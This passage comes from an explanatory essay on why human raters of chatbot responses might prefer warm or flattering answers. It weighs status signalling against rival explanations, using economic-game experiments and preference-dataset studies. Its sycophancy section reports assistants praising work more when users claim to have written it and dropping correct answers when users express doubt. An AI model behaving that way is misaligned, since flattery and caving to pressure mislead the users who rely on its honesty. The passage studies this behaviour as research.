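The subtraction also assumes that an audience changes nothing else, but an audience may well make people more careful. In the model, more care means less noise, which pushes log-odds further from zero. If B started at 60% in private, halving the noise would double its log-odds and raise its share to 69% with no status motive. Less noise alone can't move a typical rater away from 50%, so an even private split is a good starting point. Closer reading could still change what raters think of the responses. Bursztyn and Jensen list other complications, including a dislike of being observed for its own sake and the chance to learn from what others do.

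A good test is therefore a case where greater privacy comes with other effects that should push behaviour the opposite way. Bursztyn and Jensen describe one from Switzerland, where Patricia Funk studied the introduction of optional postal voting. Postal voting made it easier to vote but harder for neighbours to see who had voted. Convenience should have raised turnout, but overall turnout barely changed, and in small communities, where people know one another, it fell sharply. Some people had apparently been voting to be seen at the polling station.

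Changing what the audience admires also helps separate status signalling from rival explanations. In a survey experiment from a dissertation by Fiorin (2017), people were less likely to accept a politically sensitive offer if they expected the surveyor to see their decision. The gap between public and private answers disappeared when people thought that Donald Trump was more popular. If people simply disliked being watched, the gap would have remained. For raters, the status account predicts that B's share will rise when they know the audience values kindness and fall when they know it values bluntness.

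### Predictions that don't need an audience

Self-signalling, in which raters choose B to see themselves as kind, doesn't predict that visibility will matter. Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) shows that the same equations can describe a concern for reputation or for self-image. The weight on image rises with the chance that other people will see the act if the concern is reputation, and with the chance that the person will later forget why they did it if the concern is self-image. An experiment that compares private and public ratings could therefore find no difference even if every rater were self-signalling.

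Both kinds of signalling predict that raters will favour B more if they wrote the food bank prompt themselves, because the compliment and the agreement are then directed at them. If others are watching, they might like the moral language more but be warier of the praise, since falling for a compliment can look vain.

Self-signalling also predicts that raters will make more virtuous choices when their ratings are less likely to matter. Suppose a rater thinks B is worse than A by 1, but choosing B makes them feel virtuous, which is worth 0.2 to them. If their rating is certain to decide what the chatbot tells people, they pick A. If it has only a 1 in 10 chance of deciding this, the expected loss from picking B is 0.1, which is less than 0.2, so they pick B. A rater who cares only about the results has no reason to switch, because a smaller chance of mattering reduces the expected benefits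 of A and B by the same proportion.

*Moral Bias in Large Elections* (Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni, 2009) gives experimental support to a moral version of Brennan and Lomasky's argument about voting, in which options that people see as morally superior do better in large elections than in small ones. Voters in this version benefit from doing what they believe is ethical, which needn't involve status. If raters lean towards virtue when the stakes are low, that would show that they value the act of choosing, but not that they want to think well of themselves.

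Grossman (2015), in *Self-signaling and social-signaling in giving*, tested self-signalling directly by varying the chance that a person's decision to give money would take effect. A self-signaller should give more when the chance is low, because they can feel generous at a lower expected cost. For people concerned with their reputation, the prediction depends on what an observer knows. Grossman found little evidence of self-signalling and stronger evidence of signalling to others. This is a problem for any account of anonymous ratings that relies on self-image, although giving money and rating text are different enough that the result may not carry over.

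Finally, the reasons status-seeking raters give should differ from what predicts their choices. They might credit B's practical advice when they chose it for the compliment. Bénabou and Tirole mention a survey of about 1,300 people on what matters in a car. Respondents put environmental performance near the top for themselves and status near the bottom, but reversed the order for their neighbours. Interviews with car dealers gave results in between, so respondents may have been both flattering themselves and too cynical about their neighbours.

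A mismatch between the reasons raters give and what drives their choices is weak evidence of status signalling by itself, because people often don't know why they prefer something. The status account predicts more specifically that the errors will make raters look good, with raters overstating reasons such as accuracy and leaving out reasons such as praise.

### Eight reasons to choose B

| Explanation | Why the rater picks B | Would an audience raise B's share? | Would B do better if the rater wrote the prompt? | What else should change B's share |
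|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling to others | It makes them look kind | Yes, if the audience admires kindness | Yes, unless accepting praise looks vain | An audience with different values |
| Self-signalling | It makes them feel kind | No | Yes | A lower chance that the rating counts |
| Real taste | They like warmth | No | Perhaps, because praise is pleasant | Taking the warmth out |
| Warranted agreement | B is right about time and money | No | No | Different facts about the food bank |
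| Obedience to guidelines | The instructions ask for warmth | Yes, if the audience is the employer | No | Different instructions |
| Ease of reading | B is smoother | No, and it might lower it | No | Making A equally smooth |
| Guessing what others would choose | They expect B to be popular | Only if the audience checks for agreement | No | News that most people chose A |
| No preference | Chance, or whatever caught their eye | No | No | Asking again, or swapping the order |

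Real taste is the hardest rival explanation to rule out with existing datasets, because they seldom vary the audience. A user-rater who simply enjoys compliments will choose B more often than a third-party rater would, and so will a status-seeker. But B is as pleasant to read in private as in public, so taste alone would not make raters choose it more often in front of an audience, as status signalling would. An audience might also raise B's share by reminding sincere people of their values, so here too it matters whether a blunter audience lowers that share.

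An experimenter can check for warranted agreement by holding the facts fixed and reversing the user's opinion. If this food bank has full shelves and no drivers, B is right to agree with a user who says time matters more than money. In the reversed version, the user says money matters more, and B agrees with that instead. A rater who favours B in both versions isn't choosing it for being correct.

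The effect of guidelines is harder to separate from that of status signalling, because paid raters have good reason to follow instructions more closely when their employer is watching. One solution is to have them observed by people with no say over their pay. Bénabou and Tirole's theory suggests another. In their model, a reward for a good deed makes the deed less impressive, because observers can't tell whether the person did it out of goodness or for the reward. They cite Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson's blood donation experiment, in which 52% of women volunteered without payment, 30% when offered about $7, and 53% when they could pass the money on to a charity. Men's responses changed much less.

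If the guidelines require raters to reward empathy, choosing the more empathetic response shows only that a rater can follow guidelines. The status account therefore predicts that strict instructions would weaken the effect of an outside audience on raters' choices. The obedience account predicts that strict instructions would make raters choose the empathetic response more often, with or without an audience. Nobody seems to have tested this with raters.

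Ease of reading can produce the same gap between reasons and choices as status does. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that raters in preference data prefer fluent answers that are wrong and mistake longer answers for more helpful ones. B's sentiments are familiar and easy to read, while A raises an awkward fact that the reader has to consider. A rater could choose B because it reads smoothly and sincerely believe that its advice was better. But people who expect someone to check their work will probably read more closely, which should help A. On this explanation, an audience would therefore have the opposite effect to the one the status account predicts.

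Some raters may be guessing which response most people would choose, particularly if their employer checks for agreement. If raters are as cynical about other people as the car owners seem to have been, they might choose the compliment because they assume everyone else is vain. A rater paid for matching the majority would do this even if nobody learned who they were, whereas someone signalling to others needs an audience that can connect the choice to them.

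### Raters with no preference to report

The remaining possibility is that many raters have no view about A and B and pick one because the task requires an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues base their argument on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave almost random answers. They divide ratings into four types and propose consistency tests to tell most of them apart, such as repeating an item, rewording it or changing the order.

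They tried the repetition test on PRISM. Among 683 pairs in which a participant had scored closely similar material twice, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 pairs, or 19.9%. In 44 of those pairs the prompt, the response and the model were identical, and the researchers sorted these by hand:

| Type | Meaning | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but must answer | One reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
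| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The rater is confused or not paying attention | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, which may be unsettled | Agreement with a statement about people who lead insurrections scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

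These shares describe only the inconsistent cases. PRISM participants scored up to four responses side by side, so a greeting could have lost points just because a better one appeared next to it.

Ghafouri and colleagues also say that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs, far more than the 19.9% figure. The higher figure fits a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, in which 54.9% of scores differed. That pool probably includes different responses to the same prompt, since 1,500 people with six conversations each and four responses per conversation would give about 54,000 such pairs. Raters are supposed to score different responses differently, so 19.9% is the safer figure.

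The rewording test used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Americans rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Seven pairs of prompts were similar enough to compare. In three of them, Ghafouri and colleagues judged that only the wording differed, yet raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version. In the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly worse, but raters scored it as less harmful by more than 15 points 7.9% of the time.

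According to the paper's abstract, removing inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. But the second figure is actually the gap (13.19 points) between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half that gap.

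The flips come from simulations that repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%), and drawing only from inconsistent raters changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure comes from. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, on which five-person majorities flip easily.

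The measure of inconsistency also has a problem. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they vary across randomly selected prompts. But prompts within a theme differ in severity, so someone who carefully separates mild cases from severe ones can look less consistent than someone who rates them all near 100. This might partly explain why the "consistent" raters judged prompts more harmful on average.

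Even at face value, none of this is evidence of a status motive, because a rater who rates the same greeting 10 and then 100 isn't pursuing anything in particular. A status-seeking rater could also pass the tests, since someone who always picks the response that makes them look kind will be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation with people who consistently misread the instructions, for example by taking "helpful" to mean "informative".

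A status effect would be easier to detect when raters' other preferences are weak. A status payoff of 0.2 raises the share of raters choosing a response from 50% to 55% if they are otherwise indifferent, but only from 90% to about 92% if they have a clear favourite. Random answers make the effect look smaller. If 30% of raters answered at random and an audience moved the rest from 50% to 60%, the overall share would be 57%, and the estimated effect would be 0.28 instead of 0.41.

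Random swings also don't always cancel out. In two of the three pairs that differed only in wording, the average ratings were almost identical, so individual differences had cancelled out. In the reactor pair, one version averaged 79.6 and the other 64.7, presumably because the wording of one alarmed many people in the same way. Words like "dignity" could attract raters to B just as reliably without any of them caring how they looked to others, but the attraction should then be as strong in private as in public.

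## Do people answer differently when an AI will learn from them or someone is watching?

Nobody seems to have tested whether people rate the same chatbot responses differently in private and in public. The closest experiments are a series of economic games in which researchers told some players that an AI would learn from their choices. Like raters, these players knew their choices would affect how a machine behaved later.

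### Turning down money to teach an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a second player accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people play 24 rounds as the second player. In each round, the player was offered between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half the offers came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 of the players, chosen at random, that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. On every round, these players saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 were told nothing about training and saw no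 webcam.

The training group rejected more of the unfair offers, which the researchers defined as $1 to $3. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 1 time in 100. The two groups responded similarly to offers of $4 to $6.

Rejecting an offer cost players very little money. They received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 lost them 15 cents if that round was chosen. Someone who rejected all 12 unfair offers would have given up 5 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less principled if more money were at stake, but the low stakes make the game more like rating.

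The players might have been acting out of self-interest. They expected to meet the AI again, with a bonus three times as large, so teaching it to make better offers could have earned them more money. The second experiment therefore added a group of 107 people who trained an AI that only other participants would face. They rejected unfair offers about as often as the 127 people who trained an AI for themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than the 101 controls did.

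Converting the reported test statistics into standard deviations gives a rough idea of the size of these effects:

| Group compared with controls | Fewer acceptances of $1 to $3 | Fewer acceptances of $4 to $6 |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, training for themselves | 0.36 | No clear difference |
| Second experiment, training for themselves | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Second experiment, training for others | 0.69 | 0.29 |

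The effects on unfair offers are moderate but much larger than the gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation that Jordan and Rand found in private outrage. The effect on "fair" offers in the second experiment seems to come from the $4 offers. Since $4 is less than half of $10, the training groups may just have applied a stricter standard of fairness.

Future earnings can't easily explain why people gave up money to train an AI they would never encounter. Treiman and colleagues suggest that people might still have acted selfishly, by training a fair AI for others in the hope that others were doing the same for them. The researchers propose testing this with a single session, so that nobody could benefit from a later one.

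### Were they showing off?

The experiments measured which offers people rejected, not how they hoped to appear, and the researchers didn't ask about motives, according to a press release from Washington University in St. Louis, where they work. The results therefore don't show whether the players were displaying virtue, although the same press release, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, describes them as adjusting their behaviour "to appear more fair and just".

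The webcam icon is the best reason to suspect display, because only the training groups saw it and it is a fairly blunt reminder of being watched. In a 2006 experiment, Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts put pictures above an honesty box in a university coffee room. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in weeks when the picture showed a pair of eyes as in weeks when it showed flowers. But when Stefanie Northover and colleagues pooled the experiments on generosity in 2017, they found that pictures of eyes made no reliable difference. A small webcam icon is unlikely to have had much more effect.

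The researchers later removed the webcam icon, and the people training the AI still gave up money to make it fairer, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, a 2024 newspaper report. This suggests that the webcam was not the whole explanation, but the report gives no figures, so we can't tell whether the effect shrank.

Even without a picture, players still had an audience, because they knew researchers would have a record of their choices. The controls knew that researchers were recording their choices in the same way, so display can explain the difference between the groups only if players felt that training an AI made their choices more revealing or more likely to be noticed.

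Players could also have thought of the AI itself as an audience, though other research suggests that people care less about impressing machines. Alain Cohn, Tobias Gesche and Michel Maréchal found in 2022 that people were more likely to cheat on a coin-tossing task when they reported the result to a machine rather than a person. If raters feel the same way, those who think only an algorithm will read their choices should show off less than those who expect a person to look.

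One explanation is that people sincerely wanted the AI to treat others fairly. Someone who would normally accept $2 may object to an AI learning that $2 is acceptable, and in this game they can only teach it otherwise by rejecting the offer. The results from the group who trained the AI for strangers fit this explanation well. They also fit status signalling, since doing a favour for strangers is more admirable than doing one for yourself. The experiment's design doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

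Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, told the university that people might not have been thinking about future consequences at all and "could just be taking the easy way out". On this view, people are already inclined to reject an unfair offer, and hearing about the training made them more likely to act on that inclination.

Rejecting a low offer is also an odd way to show virtue, because the person rejecting it is the one it insults. They may be trying not to look like a pushover. In 2009, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues tested a version of the game in which people who rejected an offer lost their own share, while the proposer kept theirs and never found out. Between 30% and 40% of people still rejected unfair offers, compared with 60% to 70% in the ordinary game. Since rejecting the offer couldn't teach the proposer a lesson, self-respect is a plausible motive. That would be a concern for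 standing, but a rather different one from wanting to look kind.

People don't necessarily behave better when they know an AI will learn from them. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to make racist, sexist and antisemitic remarks, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Some of those users presumably also had an audience that found the results funny.

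### The change that outlasted the training

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Players again rejected more unfair offers when they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from it. The researchers then invited people back to play again and told them their choices would not train an AI. Those who had previously trained one still behaved differently from those who hadn't. According to Government Technology, the first session lasted about five minutes and the second took place two or three days later.

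The simplest version of each explanation does not fit this result well. People who were performing for whoever would look at the training data should have stopped when there were none. So should people who only wanted to teach the AI, because a rejection now taught it nothing and still cost them money.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit, but five minutes is a short time to form one. The players may instead have decided in the first session what counted as an acceptable offer and seen no reason to change their minds. In either case, the behaviour could have started because players wanted to look principled or because they sincerely wanted a fair AI, and its persistence doesn't show which.

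If researchers had the same people rate first in public and then in private, habits from the first session could persist into the second and hide an effect of the audience. It would be safer to use different people for each condition, or at least to have half of the raters start in private.

### Intuition or deliberation?

In the early experiments, the AI was learning to *make* offers, so rejecting a low one could teach it to offer more. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) changed the AI's task to learning how to *respond* to offers that people made in a follow-up session. Someone who expected to make those offers had good reason to train the AI to accept low ones. Accepting every unfair offer would have earned them more in both sessions.

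In three experiments, players rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues think this suggests that people training an AI rely more on intuition guided by social norms than on deliberate calculation.

The result makes calculated greed an unlikely explanation. It's weaker evidence that people acted on intuition, because a person can think carefully and decide that fairness is worth a few cents. A player who wanted to look fair could also have made the same choices after careful thought. Jordan and Rand's careful thinkers reported as much extra outrage as everybody else when it cost them nothing, which suggests that people who think carefully can still be trying to look good.

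*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) is the most useful of the later studies on the question of audience. Its first experiment varied whether people could choose to let their decisions train an AI, and whether they could read about how the data would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most of them didn't read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

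Agreeing to let an AI learn from them seems to have made little difference to people who opted in without reading. If a vague sense of being observed were enough to make people act more virtuously, this group should have changed too. The result fits better with the idea that people respond to what their choices will do for others, once they have understood it.

But participants chose whether to read the information. Those who read about how their data would affect strangers were probably more conscientious to begin with, and might have rejected more unfair offers anyway. Those who skipped it may have been clicking through everything. A second experiment compared brief and detailed explanations and found similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour, which also doesn't show whether reading the information had an effect. Researchers could find out by requiring a random half of the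 participants to read it.

Most people who rate chatbots casually probably resemble the ones who didn't read. A visitor to Arena may know in a general way that companies use the votes but not think about it when voting. If this kind of adjustment depends on thinking about what the data is for, contractors who have just worked through a long set of guidelines should be more prone to it than casual visitors, for reasons that need not involve status.

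### Being one trainer among many

Another group of economists, Victor Klockmann, Alicia von Schenk and Marie Claire Villeval, used a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money and the other has no say. Generosity is more plainly a sacrifice in this game. Participants first earned 1,200 points each, worth 12 euros, by searching for sequences of digits in grids of zeros and ones. The dictators then made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points. A machine-learning algorithm learned from those choices and made a 31st decision by predicting what the dictator would do. That decision also affected people's earnings.

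*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) describes an experiment in which some dictators learned that their choices would also train an algorithm to decide for a future pair of participants. They were no more generous than dictators whose choices affected only their own pair, even when they also received a later payment that depended on how well the future pair did.

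Dictators became more generous in a treatment that added a risk to themselves. As before, they would receive a later payment linked to the future pair's earnings, but now with a 50% chance of getting the payment meant for the other player. They chose the selfish option less often and gave up some of their own money to increase the total. Klockmann and colleagues say that the change was larger than a wish to maximise expected earnings could explain. Without that risk, however, concern for future strangers did not make dictators more generous.

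This seems to contradict Treiman's second experiment, where people gave up money to train an AI for strangers. At least two differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Treiman's controls didn't know about any training, whereas all of Klockmann's dictators knew from the start that an algorithm would learn from them. If that knowledge alone makes people behave better, it would have affected all the dictators equally, and comparing them could not detect it. The games also put people in different positions, and it is easier to insist on fairness when an unfair split hurts you than when you profit from it.

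The team's second study, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), varied how much each person's choices affected the algorithm. This is closer to a rater's position, because a rater is usually one of many.

| Whose choices trained the algorithm | Whose earnings its decision affected | How dictators chose |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator's alone | The dictator's own pair | More generously |
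| The dictator's alone | A different pair | About as generously |
| The dictator's and one other person's | Both pairs | More selfishly |
| The dictator's and 99 other people's | The dictator's own pair | More selfishly |

The most informative comparison is between the second and fourth rows. In both, the dictators' choices had little or no effect on their own earnings from the algorithm, so generosity cost them about the same. They were more generous when they alone were responsible for what happened to somebody else. In the published version, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) add that the resulting algorithms also favoured selfish decisions.

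Self-signalling was supposed to make people more virtuous when their choices are less likely to count, but the dictators became less virtuous. That prediction assumed that a virtuous choice feels equally good, and a selfish one equally bad, however little it achieves. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that being one of many provides an excuse. If 99 other people are also training the algorithm, a selfish choice seems to reveal less about you, so you can make it and still think well of yourself. Concern for self-image could therefore make people either more or less virtuous as their influence shrinks, depending on which falls faster, the amount they expect to give up by being virtuous or the shame of being selfish. This makes the proposed test of self-signalling less decisive than it looked.

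A rater comparing two responses doesn't usually have a selfish option of this kind, since neither response pays more, but they can save effort. If diluted responsibility works the same way on a rating site, it will probably make raters read hastily rather than prefer virtuous answers, though hasty readers may well be more easily impressed by an answer that sounds kind.

### The employer as audience

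Unlike the players in these games, paid raters have an employer to impress, and some evidence suggests that crowdworkers present themselves favourably to the people who post tasks. In a 2012 study, Judd Antin and Aaron Shaw asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India why they did the work. They compared direct answers with the results of a list experiment, a survey method that hides each person's answer among others so that nobody has a reason to distort it.

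The American workers overstated all four motives that Antin and Shaw asked about, money most of all. The Indian workers overstated a sense of purpose and understated fun and killing time. So workers adjust what they say about themselves even in an anonymous online survey, but not always to seem more virtuous. Earning a living may be a more respectable reason to give an employer than boredom. The two countries also differed in what counts as a good impression, which matters for any company that pools ratings from several countries.

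Antin and Shaw measured what workers said about their motives, not what they chose. Their finding is a direct reason to be careful with the written explanations in datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment, but only an indirect reason to doubt the raters' choices.

Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada studied a data-labelling company in Argentina and three online platforms in Venezuela for *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022). They examined 210 sets of instructions and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients. They found that the instructions built the client's view of the world into the data, and that workers who depended on the income had strong reasons to go along with it. In 2020, after fieldwork at labelling companies in Argentina and Bulgaria, Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang similarly reported that annotators mostly took it for granted that the client decided what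 a label meant.

These workers were certainly adapting to an audience, but their evident motive was to keep their jobs. Much of the work was also image labelling, where a client may have good reason to insist on its own categories. An instruction to label every van as a truck doesn't invite workers to show how kind or cultivated they are. Instructions that ask for empathy or good taste come closer to doing so, so the fieldwork would be worth repeating with people who rate chatbots.

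Instructions can influence raters even when they have no wish to please. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite research by Parmar and colleagues that found annotators pick up patterns from the dataset creators' instructions. This can make a model trained on the data look better than it is, since the test questions share the same patterns. An annotator who copies the style of an example may simply think the example shows how to do the task.

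### Choosing raters who already agree

A company can also get ratings that match its taste by hiring raters who already share it. In the data, this would look much the same as raters trying to please the company.

When OpenAI screened applicants to label data for InstructGPT, it compared their choices with those of its researchers. It also had them write responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded, and asked which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about. OpenAI had good reasons to want sensitive labelers, but applicants would almost certainly have noticed that it valued sensitivity. Those hired were presumably more sensitive than average, better at seeming so, or both. According to Lodoen and Orchard, DeepMind did something comparable when Menick and colleagues relied on a "super group" of annotators who agreed closely with experts.

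It's less clear how much difference selection makes. Ouyang and colleagues hired some contractors who had passed a screening test and others who hadn't taken it. Those who had passed agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the others about 77%. Lodoen and Orchard compare OpenAI's annotators, whom they describe as agreeing with each other 76% of the time, with Anthropic's, at 63%. This comparison is more misleading because the 63% figure is for agreement between Anthropic's workers and its researchers.

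Screening therefore doesn't seem to have made OpenAI's raters unusually uniform. It could still have moved the whole group towards the researchers' tastes, since the raters' agreement with each other doesn't show what they agree about. To tell whether raters were chosen for sharing its tastes or learned them on the job, a company would need to follow the same raters from their first day, before any feedback, and see whether their choices drifted towards its own. Companies could do this with records they already keep, but none appears to have published the result.

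### Strain as a rival explanation

An employer can change how raters choose by giving them distressing work, even if it isn't watching them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer responses that comfort immediately, validate without conditions and put off giving advice. This preference would be easy to mistake for a wish to look compassionate.

Their paper sets out a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but it has no data to test the idea. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of strain among people who compare chatbot responses. The evidence that labelling work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people look at violent and abusive material.

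The paper also considers raters who share the same conditions. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between the judgements of people in the same group is 0.1. The data then contain only as much independent information as 48 unconnected raters would provide. The 0.1 is an assumption, as nobody has measured the correlation. A correlation like this could leave a company far too confident about what its raters prefer, though it doesn't increase the average bias. The same arithmetic would apply if the members of each group shared an employer they wanted to impress.

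The planned pilot study would not test the hypothesis either. It would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model, and measure how warm and validating the responses are. The prompts cover grief and abuse, loneliness, plain factual questions, and borderline safety cases. The pilot is meant to check whether the measures are reliable and can detect differences between versions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say it can't show whether any rater's state caused those differences. An AI model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for training the second version, so a change at that stage could not be a direct result of tired or distressed people choosing badly.

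One of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation will grow with the amount of distressing material they have seen. Checking this could test the idea properly and would also help to distinguish strain from status signalling, because a rater who wants to look compassionate has a reason to favour warm responses from the first day and no obvious reason to favour them more after a hundred hours. The test would require each rater's choices in order and a record of what they had read beforehand, and the companies that hold such records have not released them.

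## Do raters prefer responses that flatter them?

Raters slightly prefer responses that flatter them. In public preference datasets, they tend to prefer responses that agree with the user. But the user was often right, and no study has shown that raters chose agreement for the sake of their own status.

This evidence is more direct than that from the economic games because it comes from real choices between chatbot responses. But nobody controlled what the responses contained, so researchers have to work out afterwards why raters preferred one response to another.

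### A first look at HH-RLHF

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first tested five chat assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The assistants gave the same poem or argument warmer feedback if the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and colder feedback if the user said they disliked it. They also often abandoned correct answers when a user expressed doubt. The researchers wanted to know whether raters had encouraged this behaviour.

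They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. They then used the features to predict which response the worker had chosen. The formula is the Bradley-Terry one again, with the difference in reward split into 23 parts:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

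Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal, while $\alpha_i$ is how much weight raters give the feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in data not used to fit it, compared with about 72% for Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which response raters preferred, though it was not always the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful responses. No feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. An effect of that size would turn an even split into 56 to 44, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.24.

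The formula had a separate term for truthfulness, so the result can't come simply from raters rewarding agreement with users who were right, at least to the extent that GPT-4 correctly identified who was right. But matching a user's preferences covers much more than flattery. For example, giving a vegetarian recipe to someone who asked for one matches a preference but isn't sycophantic. The statistical method was also based on a prior assumption that most effects would be tiny, which pulls the estimates towards zero, so the true effect may be somewhat larger.

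In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between a response that agreed persuasively and one that explained why the user was wrong. Five people judged each pair, without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

People sometimes cite this result as evidence that raters like flattery, but these workers were third parties rating responses to other people's misconceptions. Those who chose the wrong answer were persuaded by a good argument, probably a very good one, because the team had generated 4,096 agreeing responses to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

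The team also ran these comparisons on the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on the same human choices. It scored the persuasive agreement above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, and even for the hardest misconceptions it favored agreement only 45% of the time. Much of the apparent preference for agreement in the first comparison is therefore a preference for responses that give reasons.

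### Warmth in personal advice

Most requests for advice have no correct answer to check a response against. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines sycophancy by its effect on the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. Of the measures researchers have applied to preference data, this one comes closest to measuring status.

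They scored responses for three habits: emotional validation, such as telling users that their feelings make sense; indirectness, meaning suggestions where a blunter adviser would give instructions; and accepting the user's framing of the problem without questioning it. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed each habit, and it matched the majority of three human annotators between 83% and 88% of the time.

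The team compared preferred and rejected responses in two collections, one of requests for personal advice from three datasets and the other a random sample of 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Each cell below lists the figure for preferred responses first, then the figure for rejected ones.

| Responses | Validate emotions | Are indirect | Accept the framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice requests | 38% and 33% | 58% and 54% | 18% and 19% |
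| HH-RLHF, both halves | 5% and 4% | 47% and 41% | 55% and 55% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness half | 4% and 4% | 45% and 51% | 79% and 60% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness half | 6% and 4% | 49% and 31% | 31% and 49% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that preference datasets reward validation and indirectness but not acceptance of the user's framing. The differences are statistically reliable but small, at 1 to 6 points.

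The last two rows, from the paper's appendix, change how the HH-RLHF result should be read. The harmlessness half is the red team data, which can't show whether raters like flattery because the "preferred" response is the less harmful one, often a refusal. The helpfulness half reverses the headline pattern. Preferred responses there were no more validating than rejected ones and were less indirect, but they were far more likely to accept the user's framing.

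That 19-point gap is weaker evidence of deference than it appears, because GPT-4o was instructed to count a response as accepting the framing if it works towards the user's stated goal. When a worker pastes in an article and asks for a summary, for example, they should prefer a response that provides one to a response that questions whether they need it.

The advice requests raise a different problem, because not all the preferences came from people. According to the appendix, 946 of the requests came from PRISM, 359 from LMSys and 99 from UltraFeedback. PRISM's participants supplied its scores, but UltraFeedback's came from GPT-4, which has no social status to protect. Cheng and colleagues don't specify who supplied the LMSys preferences or give results for PRISM alone.

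UltraFeedback's 99 requests are too few to matter much, because on their own they would need a gap of about 70 points to produce a 5-point gap in validation across the whole collection. But UltraFeedback and LMSys together could produce the same overall gap with a gap of about 15 points, so PRISM's participants may not have favoured validation at all. The team also compared each PRISM participant's highest-scored response with their lowest, which should give larger gaps than comparing typical pairs.

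A more basic objection is that the scores count ordinary kindness as sycophancy. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) describe a user who believes the earth is flat and whose peers have just humiliated them for it. A good response would be firm that the earth is round and kind about the humiliation. ELEPHANT would mark that kindness as validation, since its instructions to GPT-4o list "I'm sorry to hear this" as an example. Pulipaka and colleagues worry that developers will make models cold by training them to do well on such tests.

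Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that validation is sometimes appropriate, so when they test chatbots on advice requests, they subtract the rate at which human advisers validate people. They don't make this correction when they compare preferred and rejected responses. A rater who picks the warmer of two sensible replies to a lonely person therefore raises the validation score just as much as one who picks undeserved praise.

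### Agreement that users deserved

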